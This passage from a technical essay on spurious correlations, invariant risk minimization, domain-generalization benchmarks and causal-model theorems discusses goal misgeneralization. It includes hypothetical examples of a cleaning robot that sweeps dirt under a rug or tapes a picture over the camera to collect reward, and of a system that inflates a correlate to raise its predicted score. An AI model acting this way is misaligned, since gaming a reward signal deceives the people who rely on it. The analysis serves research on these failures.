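| 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| infinite (causal predictor) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary least squares ties with the causal predictor when scoring differs twice as much as it did in training. At every finite size of shift, some predictor with weight on R beats the causal one, but you have to know the size in advance to choose it.

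Bühlmann admits he has no fully satisfactory way to choose γ. He suggests reading it as the strength of the future disturbances one wants to protect against, relative to the differences already in the data. The alternative is to leave out one training domain at a time and pick the γ with the best worst-case result, but this assumes that the new domain lies within the range of the old ones. Anchor regression also protects only against shifts that move variables up or down while the structure of the system stays the same. A fall in s changes how coughing responds to damage, and an outright intervention on R cuts the link. Neither is a shift of this kind, so even a carefully chosen γ might not protect against the changes that matter most here.

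### Accuracy on the line

If real shifts were often large enough for causal predictors to win, comparisons of many ordinary models should show it. In this literature, a spurious correlation is one that raises accuracy in the training domain and lowers it elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that is trained on cows on grass and camels on sand and learns to classify any animal on grass as a cow. The models that rely most on grass should be among the most accurate in the training domain and the least accurate in a desert.

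*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found almost the reverse. Models that were more accurate in the training domain were also more accurate in the new one, and the relation was nearly linear. It held for variants of two standard image collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about the position of objects. It also held across architectures, training settings, amounts of data and training times. The relation was weaker in some cases, including some artificially corrupted images and Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals.

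The formal version stretches accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. Accuracy on the line means that for some a > 0 and small ε,

|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training domain) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new domain)| ≤ ε

for every model. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. It also fitted an earlier result: Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialized methods on seven datasets.

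The coughing example shows the limits of this inference. Consider the models (1 − w)X + wR, where w is the reliance on the correlate R and runs from 0 to 0.5. As w rises, training error falls steadily from 1 to 0.5. In a new domain with s = 0.8, error also falls, from 1 to 0.62, so the models that rely most on the correlate do best in both domains. At s = 0.2, error dips slightly and then climbs to 1.22. Every increase in reliance raises the error only when s is 0 or below. A straight rising line is therefore decent evidence that the correlates in that test set kept most of their strength, but it is no evidence that the models avoid them.

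Differences in general skill between models can also hide the harm from relying on grass. A larger network may recognize both cows and grass better than a small one. Its better recognition of cows could raise its accuracy in the desert even if its reliance on grass reduces the gain.

### Benchmarks in which nothing reverses

Olawale Salaudeen led two replies to the optimistic reading. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift they are supposed to test. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*,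 states one such condition: in the new domain, the non-causal correlations must reverse, or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

Both routes are possible in the coughing example. The strength s can fall below 0.38, or s can stay at 1 while the noise in R grows. With noise of variance N, the all-features error is 0.25 + 0.25N, which exceeds the causal predictor's error of 1 when N exceeds 3. Tripling the noise variance is therefore enough to eliminate the all-features predictor's advantage, even if no relationship reverses.

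Colored MNIST clearly meets the condition. Its handwritten digits are coloured red or green so that colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label in one test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that baseline methods kept high accuracy in the two domains where colour had its usual relationship to the label, but did poorly in the domain where that relationship was reversed. The gap between worst-case and median accuracy stayed wide after adding a training domain with the usual relationship, but became much smaller after adding one with the reversed relationship.

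But Colored MNIST is artificial. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring in new kinds of input from shifts that change correlations, and observes that research had long concentrated on datasets dominated by the first kind. In their audit, Salaudeen and colleagues find that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. They recommend looking for more well-specified datasets in natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

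A benchmark can be misspecified as a test of whether a method resists spurious correlations and still be a useful sample of what happens when data come from somewhere new. If researchers keep collecting photographs and medical scans from new places and the correlates keep holding up, that gives the optimist some evidence that such places rarely break them. The evidence is limited because nobody drew these datasets at random from the situations that deployed systems will face.

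### Subsets that averages hide

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the other reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They accept that the average looks good and examine what goes into it. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded each model's accuracy in the training domain and which examples from the new domain it classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of the new-domain examples, of a given size, on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with training-domain accuracy. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

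They call a correlation of −0.3 or lower an inverse line. The table lists the largest subsets that met this threshold. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few outliers affect it less.

| New domain | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Share of examples | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
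| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays support the claim that such subsets sometimes make up more than half of the test set. The X-ray evidence is strong, though. For a subset of 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the total, both correlations are −0.99, so the order of the models is almost perfectly reversed. The evidence for PACS and hospital 5 is much weaker because the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold when the measure changes, but that isn't true of those two rows.

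Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one, which fits the table better.

### The danger of choosing examples after the fact

A search for examples on which good models do badly will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues took several precautions. They used 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to tune the search and 20% to measure the correlation. The negative correlation also appeared, though more weakly, when the models used to choose the subset and those used to test it came from different architecture families. Random subsets still showed the positive correlation. Subsets chosen independently at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

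These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of particular models, but they don't hold out any examples. All the models learned from the same training data, so new models would probably get the same images wrong as the old ones.

The size of a subset is also a poor measure of the harm. Suppose two models are tested on 100 images. Both classify 60 correctly, only the better model gets another 30 right, and only the worse model gets the last 10 right, so their accuracies are 90% and 70%. On a subset made up of the 60 easy images and the 10 that the better model gets wrong, the worse model scores 100% and the better one 86%. The model with higher overall accuracy is therefore less accurate on a subset containing 70% of the test set, even though it does worse on only 10 images. This can happen with OODSelect because it must select a fixed number of images, and it can include images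 that every model treats alike without changing which model does better.

The better models could fail on the remaining images because of a spurious correlation, but also because the labels are wrong. A better model is more likely to give the true answer to a mislabelled X-ray, and the evaluation then counts that answer as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by showing that the most frequently misclassified examples usually have a correlation near zero. But an example that every model gets wrong can't correlate with anything, so this comparison misses mislabelled examples that only the good models "fail". *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

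Running the same search on held-out images from the training domain, where no shift has occurred, would directly test for circularity. If it found inverse subsets of similar size there, the subsets would be little evidence about new domains. Salaudeen and colleagues compare their selection with random examples, the hardest examples and those farthest from the training data, but not with subsets found by searching held-out training-domain images.

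They offer some evidence that the chosen examples have something in common. A group of findings labelled "Pleural Other" occurs in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all X-rays from the new domain. They also report that models which improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions. This is the most useful result of the search because anyone can define such a group beforehand and check it on new patients. Their attempt to have AI models describe the subsets in words was less successful. One description of the VLCS subset was "x-ray or radiographic", although the subset consists of ordinary photographs.

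Better evidence that OOD performance doesn't always rise with ID performance comes from a study that doesn't depend on the search. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a more diverse selection of models than earlier studies and found inverse relations on several real datasets. This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

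### A feature claim with a threshold

Relying on causes beats relying on all correlates only if the correlates lose enough of their predictive value in the shift. When the recorded causes are weak, the correlates may have to lose nearly all of it. The theory therefore predicts that an all-features predictor will win under a mild shift, so the tabular results don't refute the feature claim, even without the objection by Machlanski and colleagues that the causes in that data were themselves unstable. The claim is still true under its conditions, but it is much less useful as general advice, because anyone who recommends causal features now has to argue that a large shift is coming.

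How likely a reversal must be before the causal predictor is the better choice depends on which errors one wants to avoid. Suppose that each new domain has s = −1 with probability p and s = 1 otherwise. The all-features predictor has an average error of 0.5(1 − p) + 3.5p, which exceeds 1 only if p is greater than 1/6. A company that cares about average accuracy should therefore keep the coughing score unless it expects a reversal in more than one hospital in six. Someone for whom a single error of 3.5 would be a disaster might drop the score at a much lower probability. Much of the disagreement between people who cite benchmarks and people who cite worst cases is about whether to minimize average error or avoid large errors.

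Goal misgeneralization is almost by definition a worst-case problem, because it happens only when the proxy and the goal separate. In the coin game, moving the coin removed most of the connection between the right-hand end of the level and the reward, a shift closer to s = 0 than to the difference between two American regions.

Accuracy on the line gives real but narrow support to the view that the worry is overstated. Correlates do seem to remain predictive in many datasets gathered from new places. The support is weaker for systems that act, because changing a correlate need not change the outcome, just as giving away shorts sold no extra ice cream. If someone forces the coughing score to a value r, the all-features error becomes 1.25 + r²/4, which has no upper limit. A system rewarded for high predicted values of Y would gain by pushing r as high as it could, since each extra unit of R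 raises the prediction by half a unit without changing Y.

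## Whether training methods find the causes

A predictor built on causes keeps working under shifts that make an all-features predictor fail, but someone has to identify the causes first. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by hand, using published research. A network trained on pixels or text has no list of features to choose from, so this remedy for goal misgeneralization works only if training itself can find the causes.

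### Looking for relations that stay the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find a target's causes using data from several domains. Under the invariance assumption, a regression of the target on its direct causes should be the same in every domain. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tries every set of features, fits a separate regression in each domain, and keeps the sets whose regressions agree in their coefficients and the spread of their errors. With high probability, the set of true causes is one of those kept. The procedure then selects as causes only the features in every remaining set.

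In the original coughing example, exposure is X, lung damage is Y = X + e, and the coughing score is R = sY + n. Suppose s is 1 in hospital A and 0.5 in hospital B.

| Features used | Best rule in A (squared error) | Best rule in B (squared error) | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | Yes |
| X | X (1) | X (1) | Yes |
| R | 0.67R (0.67) | 0.67R (1.33) | No, the errors differ |
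| X and R | 0.5X + 0.5R (0.5) | 0.8X + 0.4R (0.8) | No |

The procedure correctly rejects both sets that contain coughing. It keeps the set containing only exposure, but it also keeps the empty set, because lung damage has the same distribution in both hospitals. These two sets share no feature, so the procedure identifies no cause. If exposure varied more in one hospital, lung damage would too, and the procedure would reject the empty set and identify exposure as a cause. Requiring a feature to appear in every remaining set may be one reason the procedure returned causes in only one of the six tabular tasks on which Nastl and Hardt ran it.

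Invariant causal prediction does not scale to images. Thirty features already give about a billion subsets to test, and a single pixel does not cause a photograph to show a cow. The procedure also rejects the true causes if the noise in the target is larger in one domain than in another.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, raised these problems and replaced the search over sets with an objective for training neural networks. The network turns an input into a representation Φ, and a final layer w turns the representation into a prediction. R^e is the average error in training domain e. The objective is

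min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all final layers w̄, in every training domain e.

Minimizing the sum alone would be ordinary training. The constraint also requires a single final layer to be the best one for each domain separately. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. If Φ's output includes information about grass, the best final layer for the second country relies on it more than the best one for the first, so no single layer is best for both. The network can satisfy the constraint by removing that information from Φ's output.

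Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for every domain at every step. The practical version therefore fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ_e { R^e(Φ) + λ · [d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }.

The derivative measures how fast the error in domain e would change if all the predictions were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. For squared error it equals −2·E[Φ(Y − Φ)]. It is zero when no rescaling would improve the predictions in that domain. λ sets how strongly training penalizes a nonzero derivative, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

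Invariant risk minimization allows the amount of noise to differ between domains, because it compares only the best rules and not the size of their errors. For the same reason, it can fail to pick out the cause. In the coughing table, 0.67R is the best rule based on R in both hospitals, so it satisfies the constraint. Its average error is 1, the same as that of X, so the objective does not favor exposure to coughing. Other pairs of hospitals produce similar ties. With s = 1 and s = 0, for example, the rule 0.5X + 0.5R ties with X. Adding a third hospital with a different value of s breaks the tie and leaves X as the only useful rule.

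### What the training data must contain

Both methods need each example labeled with the domain it came from. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that researchers routinely destroy this information by shuffling their data. Splitting a shuffled dataset in half at random doesn't restore it, since both halves then follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable produces domains that differ, but it can also create new spurious correlations and break the invariance that the method is meant to find.

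Both methods also work only if the proxy's relation to the target varies between training domains. In the coin game, that relation was the same in every training level, so neither method would detect any variation, however one divided the levels into domains.

A relation can be stable across varied domains without being causal. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, give the example of artifacts that appear in every domain because all the images went through the same processing. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* proves that a representation can also pass the invariance test when it contains only some of the causes, and then fail later when one of the missing causes shifts.

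### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, flipped 25% of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green based on its resulting label. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape is therefore a causal feature of the label, and the colour is an anticausal one.

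A rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, and no rule that ignores colour can do better. A rule that follows colour is right 85% of the time in training. Combining the two doesn't help, because when they disagree in training, colour is right about 65% of the time. So even a network that recognized every digit perfectly would minimize its training error by following colour on every image, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't change that. The network would then score 10% in the test domain.

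In practice, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. (A training score above 85% suggests that the network had memorized some of the randomly flipped labels.) Invariant risk minimization scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only greyscale images, which could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Invariant risk minimization therefore closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between ordinary training and the greyscale network.

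Later experiments in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) include versions of the task in which colour is the stable feature and shape is the unstable one. The practical penalty's failures are clearer in those versions.

The way researchers chose settings was also a problem. They usually pick λ, the learning rate and when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. On those images a model that follows colour scores 85% and a model that follows shape scores 75%, so this procedure rejects the shape model, which is the one we want. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that work on Colored MNIST had made these choices using the test domain, which should be used only for the final evaluation.

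The DomainBed testbed made model selection a central issue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it in 2020 to compare nine algorithms under three ways of selecting models. They found that ordinary training matched the specialized methods, and they argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the gains specialized methods had shown on Colored MNIST vanished once the test domain was no longer used to select models.

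DomainBed's overall result is weak evidence against the methods because most image benchmarks lack a harmful shift. In Colored MNIST, however, the relationship between colour and label reverses by design.

### How many domains are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that part of the problem is the objective itself. In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, some invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between domains. In domain e, the environmental features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². The learner sees some mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from E training domains.

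When the mixture is linear, the best solution to the objective is the right one if and only if E > d. With fewer domains, one can find a direction p among the environmental features that satisfies

p·μ_e = c · σ_e² for every training domain e.

These are E equations in d unknowns, so they have a solution whenever E ≤ d and the means are linearly independent. If p has length 1, the best weight on this combination of features is 2c in every training domain. The combination therefore looks invariant, but nothing guarantees that the best weight will be the same in a new domain. Adding the combination to the invariant features lowers the training error, so minimizing the objective favors the predictor that includes it. Under some conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has lower training error than the correct one.

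Five hospitals can thus rule out at most four environmental features in this model, and a set of medical images could easily have hundreds. The number of hospitals needed depends on the model (the coughing example needed three for one environmental feature). Arjovsky and colleagues' own condition for the linear case also requires many domains, but they observed that two were often enough in experiments. Colored MNIST has two training domains and only one feature to rule out, so it may overstate how often two are enough.

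When the mixture can be nonlinear, adding domains no longer reliably solves the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training domain's environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls, their predictor uses only the invariant features, and outside them it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor. With 100 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius √200, at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside. The penalty on this predictor is therefore tiny, and it would take an enormous amount of data to tell it apart from a truly invariant one.

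In a new domain far from the training domains, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor does no better than one produced by ordinary training. If the correlates reverse strongly enough there, it can be wrong on about 97% of examples. Ordinary training already does reasonably well in domains close to the training ones, so the guarantee is needed mainly in distant domains, where it fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several later alternatives to invariant risk minimization.

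This proves that a bad solution exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but whether training reaches such a solution is an empirical question.

### A false feature in hospital records

Zhang and colleagues used data from 30,680 intensive-care patients to predict, from the first 48 hours of a stay, whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained models on patients from three regions of the United States and tested them on patients from the South. In the original data, models trained with ordinary methods did as well in the South as models trained on southern patients, so there was no drop in performance for a specialized method to fix.

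They then gave the models a false feature, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped, so that there would be a problem to fix. In the most extreme version, they flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the entries in the three training regions and 90% in the South. A clinical equivalent might be a code that one hospital system enters mostly for dying patients and another mostly for recovering ones. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is chance.

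| Average share flipped in training | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Best of seven specialized methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

A model trained without the false feature scored between 0.87 and 0.88. In the extreme case, the best method closed about a sixth of the gap between ordinary training and training without the feature, and it still did worse than guessing. The comparison model used every genuine feature in the record, causal or not, so the gap measures only the value of avoiding one bad correlate. The methods mostly failed to do even this, which is a smaller goal than relying on causes alone.

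The scores in the table come from models selected on the training regions. Zhang and colleagues also selected models on a separate group of hospitals in which the false feature was pure noise. In the extreme case, this raised the score for ordinary training from 0.305 to 0.678. Invariant risk minimization became the best method, at 0.733. The scores varied a lot between runs, but changing the validation data helped far more than changing to any other training method.

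More varied training data also helped. In another version, Zhang and colleagues added noise to each patient's recorded weight and made the noise depend on whether the patient died. When the strength of this dependence differed more between the training regions, the score rose from 0.388 to 0.556 for ordinary training and from 0.440 to 0.655 for the best method. We would expect this from the theory of invariant prediction, because a larger difference between domains is easier to detect.

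### Claims of success up to 2026

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) achieved the best result on Colored MNIST without access to the test domain in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, with 69.7% accuracy in the domain with reversed colours, where the ceiling is 75%. Their method first trains a network to predict which domain an image came from, given the image and its label. Only colour can help with this in Colored MNIST, so the network learns to extract it. The method then pairs each image with one that has the same extracted features but the other label, such as a red 3 with a red 7. Colour doesn't predict the label within these pairs, so a classifier trained on them has to use shape.

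Li and colleagues balance the validation images in the same way. A model that follows colour then drops to about 50% accuracy, while one that follows shape stays near 75%, so choosing the most accurate model now picks the one that follows shape.

This is evidence for the method claim, but the method relies on colour being the only thing that differs between domains once the label is known. In many real problems the causes differ too. If hospitals A and B served populations with different exposure to the pollutant, exposure would help to identify the hospital, and the method would discard it along with the coughing.

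Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid depending on one such assumption. Their method, SaCRL, considers three kinds of invariance, each suited to a different causal structure, and gives the most weight to the one that the data violate least. They report that SaCRL achieved the highest accuracy on three DomainBed datasets. But they disclose that they chose the strength of the invariance penalty, from four values, by accuracy in the test domain. Ordinary training has no such penalty to adjust, so the comparison favours SaCRL.

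Even with this help, SaCRL scored 45.2% on Colored MNIST, which is below chance. With most of the network frozen, its average lead over ordinary training on the three image datasets was between 2 and 4.5 points. Behnam and Wang report training the whole network on only one split, where SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. That split consists of ordinary photographs, on which every method was already close to its limit, so it is a weak test of whether SaCRL improves on ordinary training.

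Behnam and Wang say invariant risk minimization scored poorly (21.3%) because it enforces the wrong invariance for this task. That seems doubtful, because Arjovsky and colleagues had pointed out that, in Colored MNIST, matching the features given the label could in principle work as well as matching the label given the features. A representation of shape alone satisfies both conditions.

| Colored MNIST, reversed-colour domain | Data used to select the model | Accuracy |
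|---|---|---|
| Following colour only | (calculated) | 10% |
| Ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues | Test domain | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization, Arjovsky and colleagues | Test domain | 66.9% |
| Balanced pairs, Li and colleagues | Balanced images from training domains | 69.7% |
| Ordinary training, Behnam and Wang | Test domain | 27.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization, Behnam and Wang | Test domain | 21.3% |
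| SaCRL, Behnam and Wang | Test domain | 45.2% |
| Following shape only | (calculated) | 75% |

The same method scores 66.9% in one row and 21.3% in another. Behnam and Wang used fewer images and a different network, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a method whose score varies this much with the details of training is hard to rely on.

Cheng and Li take a different approach. They divide a network's representation into segments, replace one segment at a time, and check whether the classifier's answers remain correct. They describe this as measuring whether a feature is causally effective, and report consistent gains across several image benchmarks. However, the test directly measures whether a feature affects the classifier's answer rather than whether it affects the true label. In the training domains of Colored MNIST, a classifier that follows colour would give wrong answers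 when the colour segment was replaced, so colour would look highly effective.

### Missing a cause that would have helped

*Invariant risk minimization* has also failed on a coloured version of MNIST. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours and tried two ways of dividing the training images into domains. The method did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a greyscale baseline "worked perfectly", showing that ignoring colour would have helped. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label in every training domain, so the method had no changing relation to detect.

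Mild shifts can't explain these failures. In the coloured digits and in the hospital records with the false feature, the proxy broke down badly, and models without access to it did far better than models that had to learn to ignore it. The tabular failures differ because even the hand-picked causes did worse than the full set of features. A harsher shift might reverse the tabular result and support the feature claim, but it would not make the causes easier to find.

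The two failures also need different remedies. If the recorded causes are incomplete or unstable, better algorithms won't help, and designers have to measure more variables. If the causes are recorded but training misses them, the hospital experiment suggests that more varied domains and better validation data are the most promising fixes. A designer who already knows the proxy can simply remove it, as the greyscale baseline did. Causal training methods are needed for proxies that nobody has noticed, but nobody can build a similar baseline for those proxies to measure how much the method has missed.

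## Causes of events in the world, of the intended outcome and of the recorded reward

A training method that reliably found causes would still need a specified outcome whose causes it should find. Specifying one was simple with the coloured digits, because the designers wanted the right label and the data recorded it. For a system that acts, the intended outcome and the recorded reward can differ, and the system can model its surroundings accurately while pursuing neither.

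### One robot and three causal questions

Suppose a robot cleans a living room. A ceiling camera photographs the floor, a program searches the photograph for dirt, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the program finds none. A question about the causal structure of this task could mean any of three things.

The room works the same way whatever the robot's goal is. Vacuuming removes dirt, sweeping moves it, and taping a picture over the lens changes what the camera photographs.

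Another question is what makes an outcome the one the owner intended. She wants the dirt gone, and presumably dirt under the rug doesn't count. No experiment on the room could show whether it counts, because that depends on what she wants.

The recorded reward is a number produced by a causal chain that runs from the floor through the lens, the photograph and the program. The owner's wishes affect this chain only through the people who designed it.

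The table gives made-up probabilities for three actions.

| Action | Floor is clean | No dirt in sight | Program records a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sweep the dirt under the rug | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Suppose that in training there was no rug and the robot couldn't reach the camera. Vacuuming was the only way to earn a reward, and the program gave one exactly when the floor was clean. If the robot then tapes over the lens in a new house, this is goal misgeneralization, with the recorded reward as the proxy. If it had already earned rewards in training by covering the lens, the problem would be a faulty reward.

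### What robustness requires

Theorems by Richens and Everitt concern how the environment works. They represent a task as a causal graph with environment variables C, a decision D and a utility U. The agent's policy π chooses D based on the variables it observes. Its regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best policy π*:

δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U].

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include forcing a door open and moving every object a metre to the left. A mixture applies each of several interventions with some probability.

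By Theorem 1, for almost all tasks, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph G and the joint distribution P over every variable that directly or indirectly influences U. The exceptions are finely tuned tasks, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

Theorem 2 allows mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies determine an approximate model P′ that satisfies

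|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of vᵢ. The bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links.

Theorem 3 shows, conversely, that a causal model that includes all the common causes is enough to compute an optimal policy for any utility defined on its variables, even after interventions that change how a variable depends on its causes. If the model's probabilities are off by a small ε, the policy's regret grows linearly with ε.

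The proof of Theorem 1 works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose the robot only reports whether the floor is dirty and scores 1 for a correct report. We hide the room from it and tell it that we will force the door open with probability q and otherwise clean the floor ourselves. If an open door leads to a dirty floor with probability p, the floor will be dirty with probability qp, so the robot should report "dirty" only when qp exceeds 1/2. We raise q until the report switches. A switch at q = 0.625 means that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. (If p is below 1/2, we dirty the floor ourselves instead of cleaning it.) Repeating this with the door forced shut shows whether the door affects the probability of a dirty floor.

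A robot with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between about q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so we would estimate p to be between 0.73 and 0.89. If its regret is at most 0.01, the range for p narrows to between 0.79 and 0.81.

The theorems rest on several assumptions. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed decision would work everywhere. The agent must know which shift has occurred, though Richens and Everitt note that adapting to unknown shifts is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. The agent's decision also can't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. This allows a robot that reports on dirt but excludes one that vacuums it. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to excluded cases like this one, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Finally, they take the utility as given, so the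 theorems don't cover how an agent comes to pursue one utility rather than another.

### Why the tabular results don't contradict this

Theorems 1 and 2 apply to agents that cope with an enormous range of shifts. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, and forcing it to either one. If each of the 23 features in the income task had only two values, there would be 4²³, or about 70 trillion, ways of combining these interventions, not counting mixtures of them. Nastl and Hardt tested their income predictors on one new region, New England, where a predictor can do well without any of the information it would need for the other shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less about causes.

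Having a causal model is also different from using only causes as inputs. In the coughing example, let s be how strongly lung damage shows up as coughing, X the exposure and R the coughing score. Suppose s changes from 1 to −1 in a new hospital, and we give a predictor the new value. Its best rule becomes 0.5X − 0.5R, with a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for exposure alone and 3.5 for the old all-features rule. This predictor does best because it still uses the coughing score, but with the opposite sign.

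None of the tabular predictors received this kind of information about the new domain. Their results are therefore little evidence about whether robust agents need causal models, and the theorems don't support dropping every non-causal feature from a dataset.

### Agents that act over many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. They consider an agent that accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one". A goal's depth n is the largest number of steps it can contain, and goals can offer alternatives. The agent's probability of achieving any goal of depth up to n must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action takes the environment from one given state to another, with

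|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent gets either-or goals and chooses which alternative to pursue. For instance, the robot could choose between a run of 100 attempts in which the vacuum picks up the dirt at most 75 times and a run in which it does so more than 75 times. Its choice shows which is more likely, and repeating the test with other thresholds narrows down the success rate.

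If the true rate is 80% and δ is 0.1, the bound on the error is about 19 percentage points at depth 11, 6 points at depth 101 and 2 points at depth 1,001. But for an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times the event's probability, so a competent agent might know almost nothing about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered a model with a low average error. They proved that the result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

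The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

A model that predicts the effects of actions can still leave some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same time step. The transition probabilities alone usually don't determine which one causes the other, and an agent can achieve every goal without knowing. The researchers conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For the cleaning robot, the two variables could be the dirt on the floor and the dirt in the photograph. As long as no available action makes them differ, the robot can plan perfectly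 without representing which one depends on the other, but goal misgeneralization becomes visible once something does.

### One model, any goal

By definition, an agent with low regret on the intended utility under every shift would not misgeneralize. The 2024 theorems imply that such an agent would need a causal model, but so would an agent that pursued the wrong goal just as robustly.

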